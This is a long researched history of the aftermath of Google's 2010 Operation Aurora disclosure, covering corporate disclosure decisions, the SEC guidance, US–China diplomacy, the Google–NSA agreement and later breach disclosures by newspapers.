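Drummond wrote that Google was taking "the unusual step" of sharing the information because it mattered for security, human rights and a wider debate about freedom of speech. A spokesman, Gabriel Stricker, told Helft and Markoff that one motive was to alert activists that someone might have entered their accounts. This is believable because Google had already begun to warn people privately. A public statement could also reach activists whom Google had not identified, including users of other email services.

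The human rights argument depended partly on the wider surveillance of activists, which had no proven connection with the theft. Schmidt told investors that this monitoring was "perhaps related perhaps unrelated" to the attack. Levy combines the two and writes that the hackers obtained the dissidents' contacts and plans, which is more than Google had reported about its own breach. Google had good reason to warn the activists either way, but a weaker connection would mean that the theft explains less of the decision on censorship.

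Google's later accounts put more emphasis on helping other companies. Walker said in 2022 that other victims had either not discovered the attacks or not wanted to disclose them. As a federal prosecutor, he had struggled to get companies even to approach the authorities. Google therefore felt it was important to tell the world about the attack, including "the methods of the hackers". Adkins said the same year that Google's openness had allowed other companies to come forward, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022).

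Walker's description gives the original post too much credit, since the post contained almost nothing about methods. Google also had a commercial reason to tell the story this way in 2022. It was by then selling cloud services to businesses, and the documentary series ended with an episode about protecting those customers. But Google did not invent the motive afterwards, because Vascellaro reported within a day of the announcement that the three leaders wanted to end the silence about attacks.

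### Was it a business decision?

Sceptics thought that Google was losing in China and had found a way to leave that made it look good. Google was well behind Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, and had failed to catch up. The blog post *Google vs China* (2010) quotes The Economist's report that some in Silicon Valley were asking whether the decision was "more about business than thwarting evil".

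Google had repeated trouble in China before the announcement. Officials declared its operating licence invalid soon after granting it, and Google negotiated for a year and a half to get it back. By then, Levy writes, many Chinese users had dismissed Google as an unreliable outsider. The authorities blocked YouTube, and Google withheld Gmail and other services because it did not want to store personal data where the government could demand it. In 2009 officials punished the company over pornographic search suggestions. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the Chinese business, had already decided to leave.

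Google's executives replied that the business was growing. Drummond told MacKinnon that the company had just had its "most successful quarter ever in China", and Schmidt said that the obvious business decision would have been to stay. Some investors evidently agreed. *What Google in China shows* (Ziegler, 2010) reports that they and Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, complained that Brin had acted from personal belief.

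Drummond's full answer gave the sceptics some support, however. He said that revenue from China was "not material" to Google, and that a large share of it came from Chinese companies advertising to customers abroad. Google could hope to keep some of those advertisers without a Chinese search engine. JPMorgan expected Google to make about $600 million in China in 2010, while Google's worldwide revenue in the last quarter of 2009 alone was $6.7 billion. Leaving would therefore cost Google little at first. The larger loss would be future growth in a fast-growing market, though nobody could say how much of it Google would have won from Baidu.

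The business explanation also fits poorly with how Google behaved. On 12 January it asked to negotiate rather than withdrawing. When it moved its search service to Hong Kong in March, it said it would keep research and sales staff in mainland China. Those plans gave Google good commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing the government. Leaving quietly, as the official said everyone else had done, would have been safer.

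An interview also suggests that Google had not yet decided to stop censoring when it found the intruder. MacKinnon met Drummond on 15 December 2009, a day after the date the documentary gives for the detection. He defended Google's presence in China and said that it was better "to try to navigate it as best you can" than to refuse all compromise. This is only modest evidence. Drummond, as chief legal officer, was unlikely to announce a change of policy before his colleagues had agreed on it, and Brin told The Wall Street Journal that the company was already weighing its options.

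eWeek's *Google's Handle on China Flap Freezes the Evil Meter* took a middle position. Google's business depended on users trusting it with their data, so protecting activists also protected the company. This is more plausible than either pure principle or a disguised retreat. Google's weak position probably made it easier for Brin to win the argument about censorship, but it does not explain why Google disclosed the theft. If the company had only wanted an excuse to leave, it could have blamed censorship alone. Instead it admitted that intruders had robbed it, at a time when Schmidt was telling investors how quickly he expected its services for business customers to grow.

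## How the other targeted companies responded

Few of the other companies publicly disclosed an attack. Adobe did so on the same day as Google and Rackspace did the next day, but most of the rest declined to comment or issued statements that did not confirm an attack. The table lists the main companies that reporters or leaked emails connected with Operation Aurora, along with Intel, which reported a similar incident.

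| Company | Public response | Did it say it was a victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Blog post, 12 January 2010 | Yes |
| Rackspace | Blog post, 13 January 2010 | Yes, of one compromised server |
| Juniper Networks | Statement, 14 January 2010 | Unclear |
| Symantec | Statement, 14 January 2010 | No |
| Intel | Annual report, February 2010 | It reported an incident but no link to Google's |
| Akamai | Article by its security chief, 2019 | Yes |
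| Yahoo | Would not say | No |
| Northrop Grumman | Declined to discuss specific attacks | No |
| Dow Chemical | Did not reply to reporters | No |
| Morgan Stanley | Declined to comment, 2011 | No |
| DuPont | Denied it | No |

### What the companies admitted

Adobe wrote in a post that it had learned on 2 January of a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on network systems that it and other companies managed. It mentioned neither Google nor China, and said it had no evidence that the attack had compromised any sensitive data. An Adobe spokeswoman first told Krebs on Security that the incident had nothing to do with Google's, then that the two appeared to be related. Bloomberg later reported that Adobe had blamed hackers based in China, but Adobe's post contains no such claim.

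Rackspace called itself "a very small part of this situation", according to CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack*. The company said the attackers had compromised one server but no customer data. They had copied Google's source code to Rackspace's computers, so they probably targeted the company more to use its servers than to steal its information.

Sources conflict on whether Symantec and the network equipment maker Juniper confirmed that they were targets. *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface* (Claburn, 2010) reported that both had. *Juniper confirms cyber attack after Google case* (Ando and Finkle) also reported that Juniper had said it was a victim, but in the statement it quotes, Juniper said only that it had become aware of an attack "against a number of companies" and was investigating. IT World Canada's *Juniper, Symantec investigating after Google attack* more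 accurately reports that neither company said it had been hacked. Symantec said it was investigating "to ensure we are providing appropriate protection to our customers", which a security company could say even if it had not been attacked itself.

The Washington Post named Yahoo, Dow Chemical and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman as further targets, but none of them confirmed it. Northrop Grumman said it shared its knowledge of attacks with others in the defence industry, according to Dark Reading's *More Victims Of Chinese Hacking Attacks Come Forward*. Some companies that said nothing publicly may therefore have been sharing information with each other, or with the Pentagon through its scheme for contractors.

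Intel wrote in its annual report to the SEC, *Form 10-K* (2010), that attempts to break into its systems were "sometimes successful". It disclosed a "recent and sophisticated incident" in January 2010 and said this happened around the same time as Google's. It did not say whether the intruders had taken anything. Claburn (2010) noted in *Intel Reveals It's Been Hacked* that Intel had not listed this risk in its earlier quarterly reports. When reporters asked about Google, an Intel spokesman replied, "The only connection is timing." Google would not say whether Intel was one of the unnamed companies, according to The Independent's *Intel says hackers attacked around time Google hit*.

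Akamai, which delivers web pages and video for other companies, gave the most useful account. Other companies could have used its lesson about administrator accounts in 2010, but it came out nine years later. In *9 Years After*, Andy Ellis (2019), Akamai's security chief, wrote that the attackers had taken over a domain administrator's account, which let them enter any system. They reached the one they were after, but the data they wanted did not exist. Ellis said Akamai then replaced such accounts with ones that had narrower access, so that a single stolen login could no longer open every system.

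The public learned about the attacks on Morgan Stanley and DuPont only because the activist group Anonymous posted about 60,000 emails stolen from their security consultant, HBGary, in February 2011. Phil Wallisch, an HBGary engineer, had written that Morgan Stanley was "hit hard by the real Aurora attacks", as Riley (2011) reported in *Morgan Stanley Hacked in China-Based Attacks That Hit Google*. Wallisch said he had read the bank's internal report, and he was writing privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to invent this. But the emails did not show what the intruders took, and HBGary was also working for the bank on other break-ins.

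DuPont emails show that Google's attackers also broke into the chemical maker, which kept the break-in secret and publicly denied it, according to *Hacking of DuPont, J&J, GE Were Google-Type Attacks That Weren't Disclosed* (Riley and Forden, 2011). Late in 2010, the FBI told DuPont's executives about a second break-in within twelve months. Two US intelligence officials later described the hacking as successful industrial espionage, according to *SEC Push May Yield New Disclosures of Cyber Attacks on Companies* (Riley, 2012). DuPont's annual reports for the period did not even list hacking as a significant risk.

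### What share came forward

Only two of the other targeted companies, Adobe and Rackspace, clearly identified themselves in the first weeks. That is 6% if the second-hand figure of 33 other companies is right. Including Juniper and Akamai, which gave its account later, makes four, or 12%. A generous count that adds Symantec and Intel makes six, or 18%.

These percentages assume that the companies that spoke up were among the 33, but nobody has published the list. Google was still declining to name the others in March 2011. The true share may also be much lower. Christopher Day of Terremark, a technology services company, told Riley that there were more than 200 known victims. Four companies out of 200 would be 2%.

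NDTV's *Yes, we were hacked, admit tech giants all in a row* (2013), a republished New York Times article, reported that only Intel and Adobe had come forward, both reluctantly and with little detail. The article omits Rackspace, and one of the two companies it names denied the connection, but it is right that few companies came forward.

Google may not have pressed the other 33 companies very hard to come forward. Claburn mentions a report that Google had asked them to, but a Google spokesperson told him it had only given them technical information. The spokesperson's account is first-hand and the report has no named source, so Google probably hoped to set an example without privately asking anyone to follow it.

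Microsoft condemned the attacks and said it had no indication that they had reached its own corporate network, but it stayed out of Google's dispute with China. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, noted that neither Microsoft nor Hewlett-Packard had backed Google, and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, as calling the incident "the Google problem". The newspaper had an interest in making Google look isolated, but Microsoft also had reasons to stay out of the dispute, since it competed with Google in search and did business in China.

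### Why the others stayed silent

Fear of the Chinese government was probably one reason other companies stayed silent, but it can't be the only one, because Adobe showed that a company could disclose an attack without saying where it came from. That week, though, an admission by any large company would have looked like support for Google's accusation, however it was worded. A company with factories or major customers in China had more to lose than Google, which earned little there.

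Investors were a second worry. Google's *Keeping your data safe* (2010), also posted on 12 January, described the other targets as "publicly listed", so they had shareholders who could sell or sue, and a duty to disclose material facts. Riley and Forden found, from the emails and from interviews with security experts, that executives were afraid investors and regulators would ask what the hackers had stolen. Executives who could not answer had a reason to stay quiet. Lawyers encouraged this caution. At General Electric, lawyers reviewed whether HBGary could have a copy of malware found on the company's network, which HBGary needed for its analysis. Steve Elefant of Heartland, a payments company that had disclosed a large breach in 2009 against its lawyers' advice, told The New York Times that many lawyers were trying to keep breaches from becoming public.

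Several of the targets also depended on their customers' trust. Symantec sold security software, and Rackspace and Akamai ran systems that other businesses relied on. Rackspace's short statement mostly reassures customers. Adobe's is similar and does not mention source code, which McAfee's researchers believed the attackers were seeking.

Uncertainty also affected how companies responded. Adobe had known about its attack for ten days and still could not say whether it was connected with Google's. Kevin Mandia of Mandiant told Riley that the hackers had been inside company networks over more than a year and had broken into some companies several times, so many victims must have faced a long investigation. A Los Angeles law firm that had just sued China over copied software told Dark Reading about a similar attempt on its staff, but said it could not know whether the same people were responsible.

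Ellis recalled that nobody wanted to be the first to attribute Aurora to a state, because anyone who turned out to be wrong would look like an alarmist for the rest of his career. That fear explains why companies avoided attribution, but it is a weaker excuse for silence about the intrusion itself, which Akamai could have described without naming a culprit.

Mandia and Day, among the best-informed investigators, both refused to name victims, citing client confidentiality. Firms like theirs could publish what they learned about the malware, but each victim decided whether to reveal that it had been attacked.

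### What defenders gained and what it cost

Google's post gave other companies' security staff very little to act on, but its private warnings were more useful to those who received them. According to IT World Canada, Google had found a server that sent instructions to the hacked machines, used it to identify other victims, and notified them. Google could have sent these warnings without announcing anything publicly.

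Companies that Google had not contacted had to guess how the intruders got in, and at first many people guessed wrong. Adobe happened to release a fix for its PDF software on the day of its and Google's announcements, and Krebs on Security suggested that the attackers might have used the flaw Adobe had just fixed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Clearing some things up about Adobe* acknowledged that its writer had suspected a malicious PDF because the two companies' statements were worded similarly. iDefense made the same mistake. A company that acted on this theory would have updated its PDF reader but left its web browser exposed.

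On 14 January, two days after Google's post, McAfee reported that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft confirmed this in an advisory the same day. The German, French and Australian governments then told the public to use other browsers until the flaw was fixed, which Microsoft did on 21 January. These steps protected people whom the intruders had never targeted.

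Microsoft also admitted that it had known about the flaw since September 2009. It issued no fix for more than three months, then released one within nine days of Google's announcement. The publicity probably led Microsoft to act faster. But proof that attackers were already using the flaw would have been a good reason to hurry anyway, so Google might have achieved some of that speedup by telling Microsoft privately.

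The technical publicity had a drawback, because the attack code was circulating before a fix was available. After somebody uploaded a copy to Wepawet, a service at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that analysed malicious web pages, the code became public and developers added it to Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. Kurtz of McAfee warned that criminals could now use it in widespread attacks. By 19 January the security company Websense had found more websites using the exploit, and the South Korean firm AhnLab reported that a link to one of them was spreading through a local messaging service. Researchers also adapted the code to work against newer versions of the browser.

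Websense described the public use it saw as "limited", so the damage before the fix was probably small. But for about a week, anyone could get a tool that a few intruders had used against chosen companies.

Google's post did not directly cause the technical benefit or this harm, since it did not mention Internet Explorer. Defenders had to wait two days for other organisations to supply the technical information. Benton Institute's *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show* credits McAfee with the details. McAfee was investigating for several victims and might have reported the flaw to Microsoft anyway. But without Google's announcement, a warning about one more browser flaw would have attracted far less attention, and governments would have been less likely to tell people to change their browsers.

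### RSA and the securities regulator in 2011

In March 2011 the security company RSA disclosed that intruders had broken into its network. The intruders endangered RSA's customers by stealing information about SecurID, its system of small devices that generate login codes for companies' staff. On 6 April the defence contractor L-3 told its employees that attackers were using the stolen SecurID information against it. Lockheed Martin suffered a similar attack some weeks later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *L-3 Communications Cyber Attacked Like Lockheed Martin*. RSA's customers needed to know about the theft to protect themselves, whereas Google's users could do little about the loss of its code.

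The other companies hit by RSA's attackers were as quiet as the other victims of Operation Aurora had been. Krebs wrote in October 2011 that, according to security experts, the attackers had used many of the same tools to infiltrate dozens of other multinational companies, but that nobody had been willing to name them. He then published a list of victims. Schneier (2011), in *Full Extent of the Attack that Compromised RSA in March*, put the list at about 760 organisations, including Google, Intel, Northrop Grumman and the US tax authority. Being on the list does not show what, if anything, an organisation lost.

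On 13 October 2011, the SEC's staff issued guidance on cyber incidents, the agency's first on the subject according to Hogan Lovells' *SEC issues first ever guidance on disclosure to investors of cybersecurity risks*. The staff wrote that a company that had suffered a material attack should probably not describe such attacks as only a possibility. If thieves took important intellectual property, the company should describe what they took and how the loss affected its business. It did not have to give details that would serve as a "roadmap" for other intruders. Intel had done part of this twenty months earlier by mentioning a real incident among its risks, but it had not described any loss.

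The SEC's guidance names no company, and the sources don't establish a direct link between it and Aurora. It began with a letter that Senator Jay Rockefeller and four colleagues sent to the SEC in May 2011. They wanted companies to report major network attacks, including thefts of trade secrets. McGrane and Gorman (2011) noted that the letter came three weeks after hackers had forced Sony to shut down its PlayStation network. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’S Guidance on Cybersecurity, Cyber Incident Disclosure* (2011) named Sony and the marketing company Epsilon as victims whose cases had given the SEC cause to act.

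The best evidence for a link is a Reuters story, *SEC Asks Companies to Disclose Cyber Attacks* (Lynch and Finkle, 2011), which lists Google first among the breaches that had created a "growing sense of urgency". But the story does not identify the incident, and Google had announced another attack on Gmail users that June. The senators' interest in stolen intellectual property fits Aurora, but also many other thefts. Aurora was probably part of the background, and the more recent breaches of 2011 prompted the request.

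Rockefeller said the SEC guidance "changes everything", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller Says SEC Guidance Fundamentally Changes the Future of Cybersecurity*. Jacob Olcott, who had managed a Senate investigation of companies' disclosure practices, told The New York Times in early 2013 that there had not been "an abundance of reporting" since the guidance. Companies still judged for themselves what was material, as the drilling company Baker Hughes had done before the guidance. In early 2011 it confirmed to Bloomberg that hackers had breached its networks, but it had filed nothing with regulators because it did not consider the breach material.

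## How Washington and Beijing responded, and what it cost Google

US officials had chosen not to publicise the findings themselves, but Google's announcement let them press China about hacking by pointing to Google's findings instead of publishing US intelligence. James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, told Harris that this let officials discuss the issues "without having to rely on classified sources or sensitive methods". He added that the decision was Google's and that he had no objection to it.

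### Washington asks for an explanation

Secretary of State Hillary Clinton responded the same evening with a short statement, which Anderson (2010) reproduced. She wrote that Google had briefed the government on its allegations, that the allegations raised "very serious concerns and questions", and that she looked to China for an explanation, but she did not say that China was responsible.

Other officials were just as careful about attribution. Helft and Markoff reported that a White House spokesman, Nicholas Shapiro, called the intrusion "that Google attributes to China" troubling and said the government was looking into it. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke used the same phrase in his statement, according to eWeek's *Clinton to Emphasize Internet Freedom as U.S. Policy*. The shared wording suggests that the administration had agreed to leave the attribution to Google.

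On 14 January David Shear, a State Department official responsible for East Asia, met the deputy head of the Chinese embassy in Washington to ask about the attacks and about censorship. Shear got no reply on the Google case, according to a senior US official cited in International Business Times' *U.S. backs Google in China spat, seeks explanation*. The next day the department's spokesman, Philip Crowley, announced that the United States would send China a demarche, a formal diplomatic message, asking how the incident had happened and what China planned to do about it (Prince, 2010, *U.S. to Seek Cyber-attack Explanation from China*). eWeek reported about a week later that the department had filed its complaint.

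Politicians were warmer towards Google than diplomats were. In *Pelosi Statement on Google Announcement on China* (2010), Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, commended the company and called its stand on censorship an example to businesses and governments. But on 20 January Alec Ross, Clinton's adviser on innovation, said that the State Department was "not the foreign policy arm of Google" and that the dispute was mainly between the Chinese government and Google and the other companies, according to AFP's *Clinton calls for Chinese probe into Google cyberattacks* (2010).

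Clinton gave a speech on internet freedom in Washington on 21 January. Officials had planned it before Google's announcement, though the Council on Foreign Relations noted signs that they had written it with Google in mind. Most of the speech, published as *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010), was about censorship, and she named several countries besides China. She mentioned Google only briefly, asking the Chinese authorities to review the intrusions thoroughly and publish the results. In a separate passage that did not name China, she said that countries or individuals behind cyber attacks "should face consequences and international condemnation", but she did not say what the consequences would be.

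She also told American companies to take "a principled stand" against censorship. In the discussion afterwards, a woman from a technology trade association asked what the State Department would do for a company whose Chinese staff had gone to jail for resisting the government's demands. Clinton replied that the department spoke out on individual cases and hoped for a candid conversation with China. Google's leaders had worried about this risk when they kept their Chinese employees out of the decision, and her answer offered companies little protection against it.

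### No penalty for the intrusion

The administration's most direct accusation came in March from an anonymous official, who told The Washington Times (2010) that the government could link the attack to Chinese state bodies "with some confidence". The official would not give details, because publishing them would make future Chinese attacks harder to identify. That concern is serious, since intruders can change their methods once they learn how investigators recognised them. But without the details, nobody outside the government could test the claim, and an unnamed official's remark to a newspaper did not commit the United States to anything.

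The United States never announced a sanction or an indictment for Aurora. Its 2014 charges against five Chinese military officers concerned intrusions at other organisations, and its 2015 accord with China dealt with future conduct.

Several things stood in the way of a penalty in 2010. Officials had stayed quiet before the announcement because of doubts about Google's evidence and fears for relations with China. US arms sales to Taiwan and a coming visit by the Dalai Lama were already straining those relations, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. The administration was also still working out its cybersecurity policy, and the coordinator it had chosen in December had not yet started work. James Lewis, a security specialist at a Washington think tank, found this somewhat ironic, telling Helft and Markoff that White House economic advisers had resisted faster action on cybersecurity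 to protect companies like Google from stricter regulation.

### Google and the National Security Agency

Google was also dealing with the US government in private. Drummond wrote in the January post, a copy of which is in Sullivan's emails, that the company was "working with the relevant U.S. authorities", but he did not name them. In early February, several newspapers reported that one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks.

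The reports relied on unnamed people. One of them told Bloomberg (*Google Said to Seek Spy Agency's Advice*, 2010) that members of the NSA's defensive branch had visited Google several weeks earlier, at the company's request, to discuss the attack, and had found little that Google's security staff did not already know. The same person said that the NSA had done similar work for other companies after attacks and, as in those cases, had drawn up a "cooperative research and development agreement" with Google so that the two could share information. Space War's *Google, US intel teaming up to fight cyberattacks*, a summary of the newspapers' reports, described the agreement as still being prepared. Google declined to comment. The NSA said only that it worked with a broad range of commercial partners.

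In *@War*, a later and fuller account, Harris wrote that Google had told both the NSA and the FBI about the intrusion. The FBI could investigate it as a crime, but the NSA needed Google's permission to help. The NSA's chief lawyer began drafting the agreement on the day of Google's announcement. The agreement took its legal form from a 1980 law meant to help companies and the government develop technology together, and it let each side keep the results private.

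Unnamed officials told Harris that Google agreed to supply information about its network traffic, and the NSA agreed to share what it knew about foreign hackers. His sources also said the NSA could examine Google's hardware and software for flaws and help trace past intrusions, but could not read users' emails under this agreement.

Harris also suggested that Google and the NSA had built a device or technique for monitoring intrusions. His evidence was an NSA spokeswoman's remark about providing "tailored solutions", but she was describing the agency's work with commercial partners in general. Harris conceded that it was unclear what, if anything, Google and the NSA had built.

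On 4 February 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for any records of an agreement with Google and of their communications about encrypting Gmail. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that such records existed, and EPIC sued. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (Leon, 2011), federal judge Richard Leon ruled for the agency, accepting its argument that even admitting to a relationship with Google would reveal whether it considered the attack a threat to government systems. EPIC had pointed out that the press had already reported the agreement, but Leon held that only an official disclosure by the NSA would count. An appeals court upheld his ruling in May 2012, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012).

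The NSA had argued that if it revealed a relationship with Google, other companies might stop working with it or reporting their own problems. In a footnote, Leon called this "a serious concern" that also favoured the agency. The ruling therefore gives companies some assurance that a court will not force the NSA to reveal that they asked it for help. It does not establish that Google and the NSA had an agreement.

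Documents show that Google and the NSA worked together later. In emails that the agency released in 2013, *Invitation to Enduring Security Framework Mobility Meeting* (Schmidt and Alexander, 2013), its director, Keith Alexander, invited Eric Schmidt and Sergey Brin to classified security meetings in 2012. He thanked Brin for three Google employees' work with the Enduring Security Framework group during 2011. The emails do not mention Aurora, and the group also included companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Apple. Google probably made some kind of agreement with the NSA in 2010, since several news organisations reported one and neither party denied it. The terms are much less certain, because the accounts of them come from people whom neither the newspapers nor Harris identified.

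### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials at first treated the affair as a question of whether a foreign company would obey the law. On 14 January, foreign ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu gave the government's first official response. "China's Internet is open," she said, adding that China welcomed foreign internet companies that followed its laws, and that those laws prohibited hacking, according to China Daily's *China says its Web open, welcomes Int'l companies* (2010). She did not mention Google by name, as WBUR's *China Tells Web Companies To Obey Controls* (2010) noted.

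On 19 January her colleague Ma Zhaoxu said more directly that foreign companies had to respect Chinese law and traditions and that "Google is no exception", according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet "Open" in Response to Google Issue* (2010).

The Chinese government also tried to keep the dispute small. Commerce ministry spokesman Yao Jian said nothing Google decided would affect trade with the United States, according to International Business Times' *China plays down Google dispute but U.S. concerned*. He Yafei, a vice foreign minister, told state media that linking the case to US-China relations would be "an over-interpretation". Newsday's *China* reported that state media mostly ignored the stolen code and the hacked email accounts and described a business dispute. Shi Yinhong, a professor of international relations in Beijing,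 told the newspaper that China's leaders wanted to confine the matter to business because a bigger dispute would hurt the country's image.

Clinton's speech made that much harder. Ma replied the next day, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech* (2010), that her criticism contradicted the facts and undermined US-China relations. He said that China supervised the internet according to its own laws and conditions, and that it was itself "a major victim of hacking". PBS's *U.S., China Spar Over Internet Freedom* reported that a state-run newspaper had accused the United States of "information imperialism". Inter Press Service's *U.S.: Clinton Criticises China over Internet Censorship* (2010) reported a further accusation that the US government used Google to impose its values abroad.

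China's industry ministry issued the bluntest denial on 25 January. A spokesman said any accusation of direct or indirect government involvement in cyber attacks was "groundless and aims to discredit China", Wong (2010) reported. Google had told reporters it did not specifically know whether the government was behind the attacks, according to International Business Times' *U.S. and Google take hard line on China Web censorship*.

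Zhou Yonglin, an official of China's computer emergency response team, made the more practical objection that Google had not reported the attack to his team, so the team could neither learn the details nor help. His point about procedure was fair, but Google could hardly have given its evidence to a Chinese official body while it suspected the Chinese state. Zhou also said that intruders had planted malicious software on 262,000 Chinese computers in the past year, and that more than 16% of these attacks came from computers in the United States. The location of the attacking computers does not by itself implicate either country's government.

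There was little evidence for the claim that Google was an instrument of US policy. Google praised Clinton's speech, but its announcement went against some American officials' preference for silence, and Harris writes that they had little warning of it. The February reports about the NSA must have made the claim easier to believe, although they concerned help that Google sought after the attack.

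Clinton's support probably made Google's negotiations harder. Russell Leigh Moses, a Beijing-based analyst of Chinese politics, told Wong that many Chinese officials saw the speech as a confrontation and that the government was becoming less willing to compromise. Within two weeks of Google's announcement, any concession to the company would have looked like giving in to Washington.

### What Google lost in China

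The talks failed, and on 22 March Google stopped censoring Google.cn and began redirecting its visitors to an uncensored search engine in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system. Drummond wrote that the Chinese government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. He called the redirection entirely legal, but acknowledged that the government could block the Hong Kong site at any time. The size of Google's remaining sales team would depend partly on whether people in mainland China could reach that site.

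Google's licence to operate a website in China came up for renewal that summer. To keep it, the company stopped automatically redirecting users at the end of June and turned Google.cn into a page with a link to the Hong Kong site. The authorities renewed the licence in July. Google kept a legal presence in China, but its users there now needed an extra click to reach a service that the state could still filter.

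Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from about 36% in the last quarter of 2009 to just under 20% a year later, according to estimates by Analysys International, a Chinese research firm. Baidu gained most of what Google lost. Another measure put Google further behind Baidu at the start. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China cited a January 2010 report that Baidu had more than twice Google's share. By either measure, Google was a substantial competitor before it moved its search service.

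Investors expected Baidu to benefit. Its shares rose about 14% the day after Google's announcement, while Google's fell less than 1%. Google's small loss fits Drummond's statement that revenue from China was not material to the company. Bloomberg reported on 4 February that Google's shares had fallen 15% since the start of the year, but it did not attribute the fall to China. Some of the fall came before 12 January, and the wider market was also falling, so the figure is a poor measure of what the announcement cost Google.

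Google's other businesses in China suffered sooner than its search engine. On 19 January it postponed the Chinese launch of two Android phones it had developed with Motorola and Samsung for the state-owned operator China Unicom. AFP reported that the dispute had forced the delay.

### The cost of disclosure and the cost of ending censorship

Most of these losses followed from Google's refusal to censor its results, not from its disclosure of the theft. Chinese officials demanded that Google obey the censorship rules but did not ask it to withdraw its account of the intrusion. The licence problem arose because Google was redirecting users to an uncensored site, which also made its search engine less convenient.

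The weeks between the announcement and the move to Hong Kong give some further evidence, because Google had disclosed the intrusion but was still censoring its results. On 21 January, nine days after the announcement, Schmidt told financial analysts that the company's business in China was "today unchanged". He had an interest in reassuring investors, however, and nine days is a short time to judge a government's reaction. The postponed phones were an exception, but the delay is hard to attribute to one cause. Google had both accused intruders in China and threatened to leave, and a phone company has good reason to hesitate over a partner that may soon close its offices.

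The two costs were not entirely separate. Google announced the theft and the ultimatum together, which made it harder for Chinese officials to compromise without appearing to give in. Shi told Newsday that the rules for Google were open to discussion but that the two sides "shouldn't have a public showdown". The dispute over Google.com in 2008 had ended quietly in Google's favour. But in 2010 the company was asking for much more, an exemption from censorship rules that applied to every search engine in China, and China would probably have refused a private request too. The publicity may still have worsened the terms on which Google stayed in the country.

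Disclosure also drew attention to Google's earlier security decisions. EPIC says it had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in March 2009 about the security of Google's online services. That June, 37 researchers and academics backed an open letter telling Schmidt that Google did not encrypt users' data in transit by default, although it already had the technology. Google added encryption to Gmail right after its announcement, which invited the question of why it had waited. This was embarrassing for a company that wanted businesses to trust it with their data, but the harm was small compared with losing nearly half its share of Chinese search revenue. Adobe had made no demands of China, so it risked only the embarrassment.

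## The New York Times and Mandiant publish evidence, 2013 to 2016

Few victims followed Google's example over the next three years, and much of what the public learned about the intruders came from the security companies that investigated them. In August 2011, Alperovitch's *Revealed* described a five-year campaign that he named Operation Shady RAT, after the remote access tools the intruders installed. Alperovitch was running threat research at McAfee, which had also investigated Aurora. He wrote that the public understood little of the threat because so few victims disclosed anything.

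McAfee had gained access to a server that the intruders used to control infected machines, with logs going back to mid-2006. Alperovitch identified 71 victims, 49 of them in the United States. He counted one American news organisation twice, for its New York headquarters and its Hong Kong bureau. He named only a few victims, such as the United Nations and the International Olympic Committee. He listed most of the others under labels such as "US Defense Contractor #5", with the month each break-in began and how long it lasted.

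Readers could see how widespread the spying was, but customers and investors could not tell which companies it had hit. The labels also made it hard for outsiders to catch mistakes. After working with the South Korean government, McAfee concluded that a Korean agency had probably not been a victim after all, and it was still trying to identify the real victim. Alperovitch argued that hacking Olympic committees was unlikely to make anyone money, which suggested that a state was responsible, but he did not accuse any country.

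The logs show 38 victims in 2009, 17 in 2010 and 9 in the part of 2011 they cover. Alperovitch thought the number fell because the intruders had switched to new malware and to servers that McAfee could not see, after defenders learned to recognise their old tools. A falling count may therefore mean only that intruders have avoided detection, which complicates every later attempt to measure whether publicity deters them.

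### Newspapers disclose their own breaches

On 30 January 2013 The New York Times published an account of a break-in on its own network, *Hackers in China Attacked The Times for Last 4 Months* (Perlroth, 2013). Perlroth reported that Chinese officials had warned that the paper's investigation into the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's relatives would "have consequences". On 24 October 2012 Times executives asked AT&T, which monitored the network, to watch for unusual activity. AT&T alerted the paper the next day, when the article about Wen's family appeared online.

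The Times briefed the FBI voluntarily. On 7 November, when it realised the intruders were still in its systems, it hired Mandiant. Investigators found that the break-in began about 13 September, but they never established how it happened. The Times watched the intruders until it had found every back door, then replaced all the compromised computers. It went public 97 days after AT&T's warning, whereas Google had taken 29 days.

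The intruders had stolen the passwords of every Times employee and used them to enter 53 employees' computers. They mainly targeted David Barboza, the Shanghai bureau chief who had written the Wen articles, and apparently wanted to find his sources. Jill Abramson, the executive editor, said that experts had found no evidence that the intruders had opened or copied sensitive material from the Wen reporting. But Perlroth reported that the intruders had written software to search for and take the emails and documents of Barboza and a colleague. Both statements can be true if the intruders took only messages that were not sensitive.

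The article gave other companies much more information than Google's post had. It described how the intruders moved through the network and installed 45 pieces of custom malware, only one of which Symantec's antivirus software caught. Mandiant attributed the break-in to a group it called APT12, short for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable intruder who keeps returning to chosen targets. The group hid the source of its attacks by routing them through computers at American universities, which the Chinese military had previously used to attack US defence contractors. It usually started work at 8 a.m. Beijing time.

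Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer, conceded that no single attack could prove that the Chinese military was responsible. The case depended on seeing the same group steal from dissidents, then an aerospace company, then a newspaper. A victim sees only its own break-in, so it can seldom make such a case without an investigator who has many clients. China's defence ministry called the accusation "unprofessional and baseless".

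Other organisations followed within days. The Wall Street Journal disclosed a breach on 31 January and said the intruders had apparently wanted to monitor its coverage of China (Lever, 2013, *Wall Street Journal says also hit by Chinese hackers*). Twitter disclosed an attack on 1 February without naming a suspect, Space Daily reported. Facebook and Apple disclosed attacks two weeks later.

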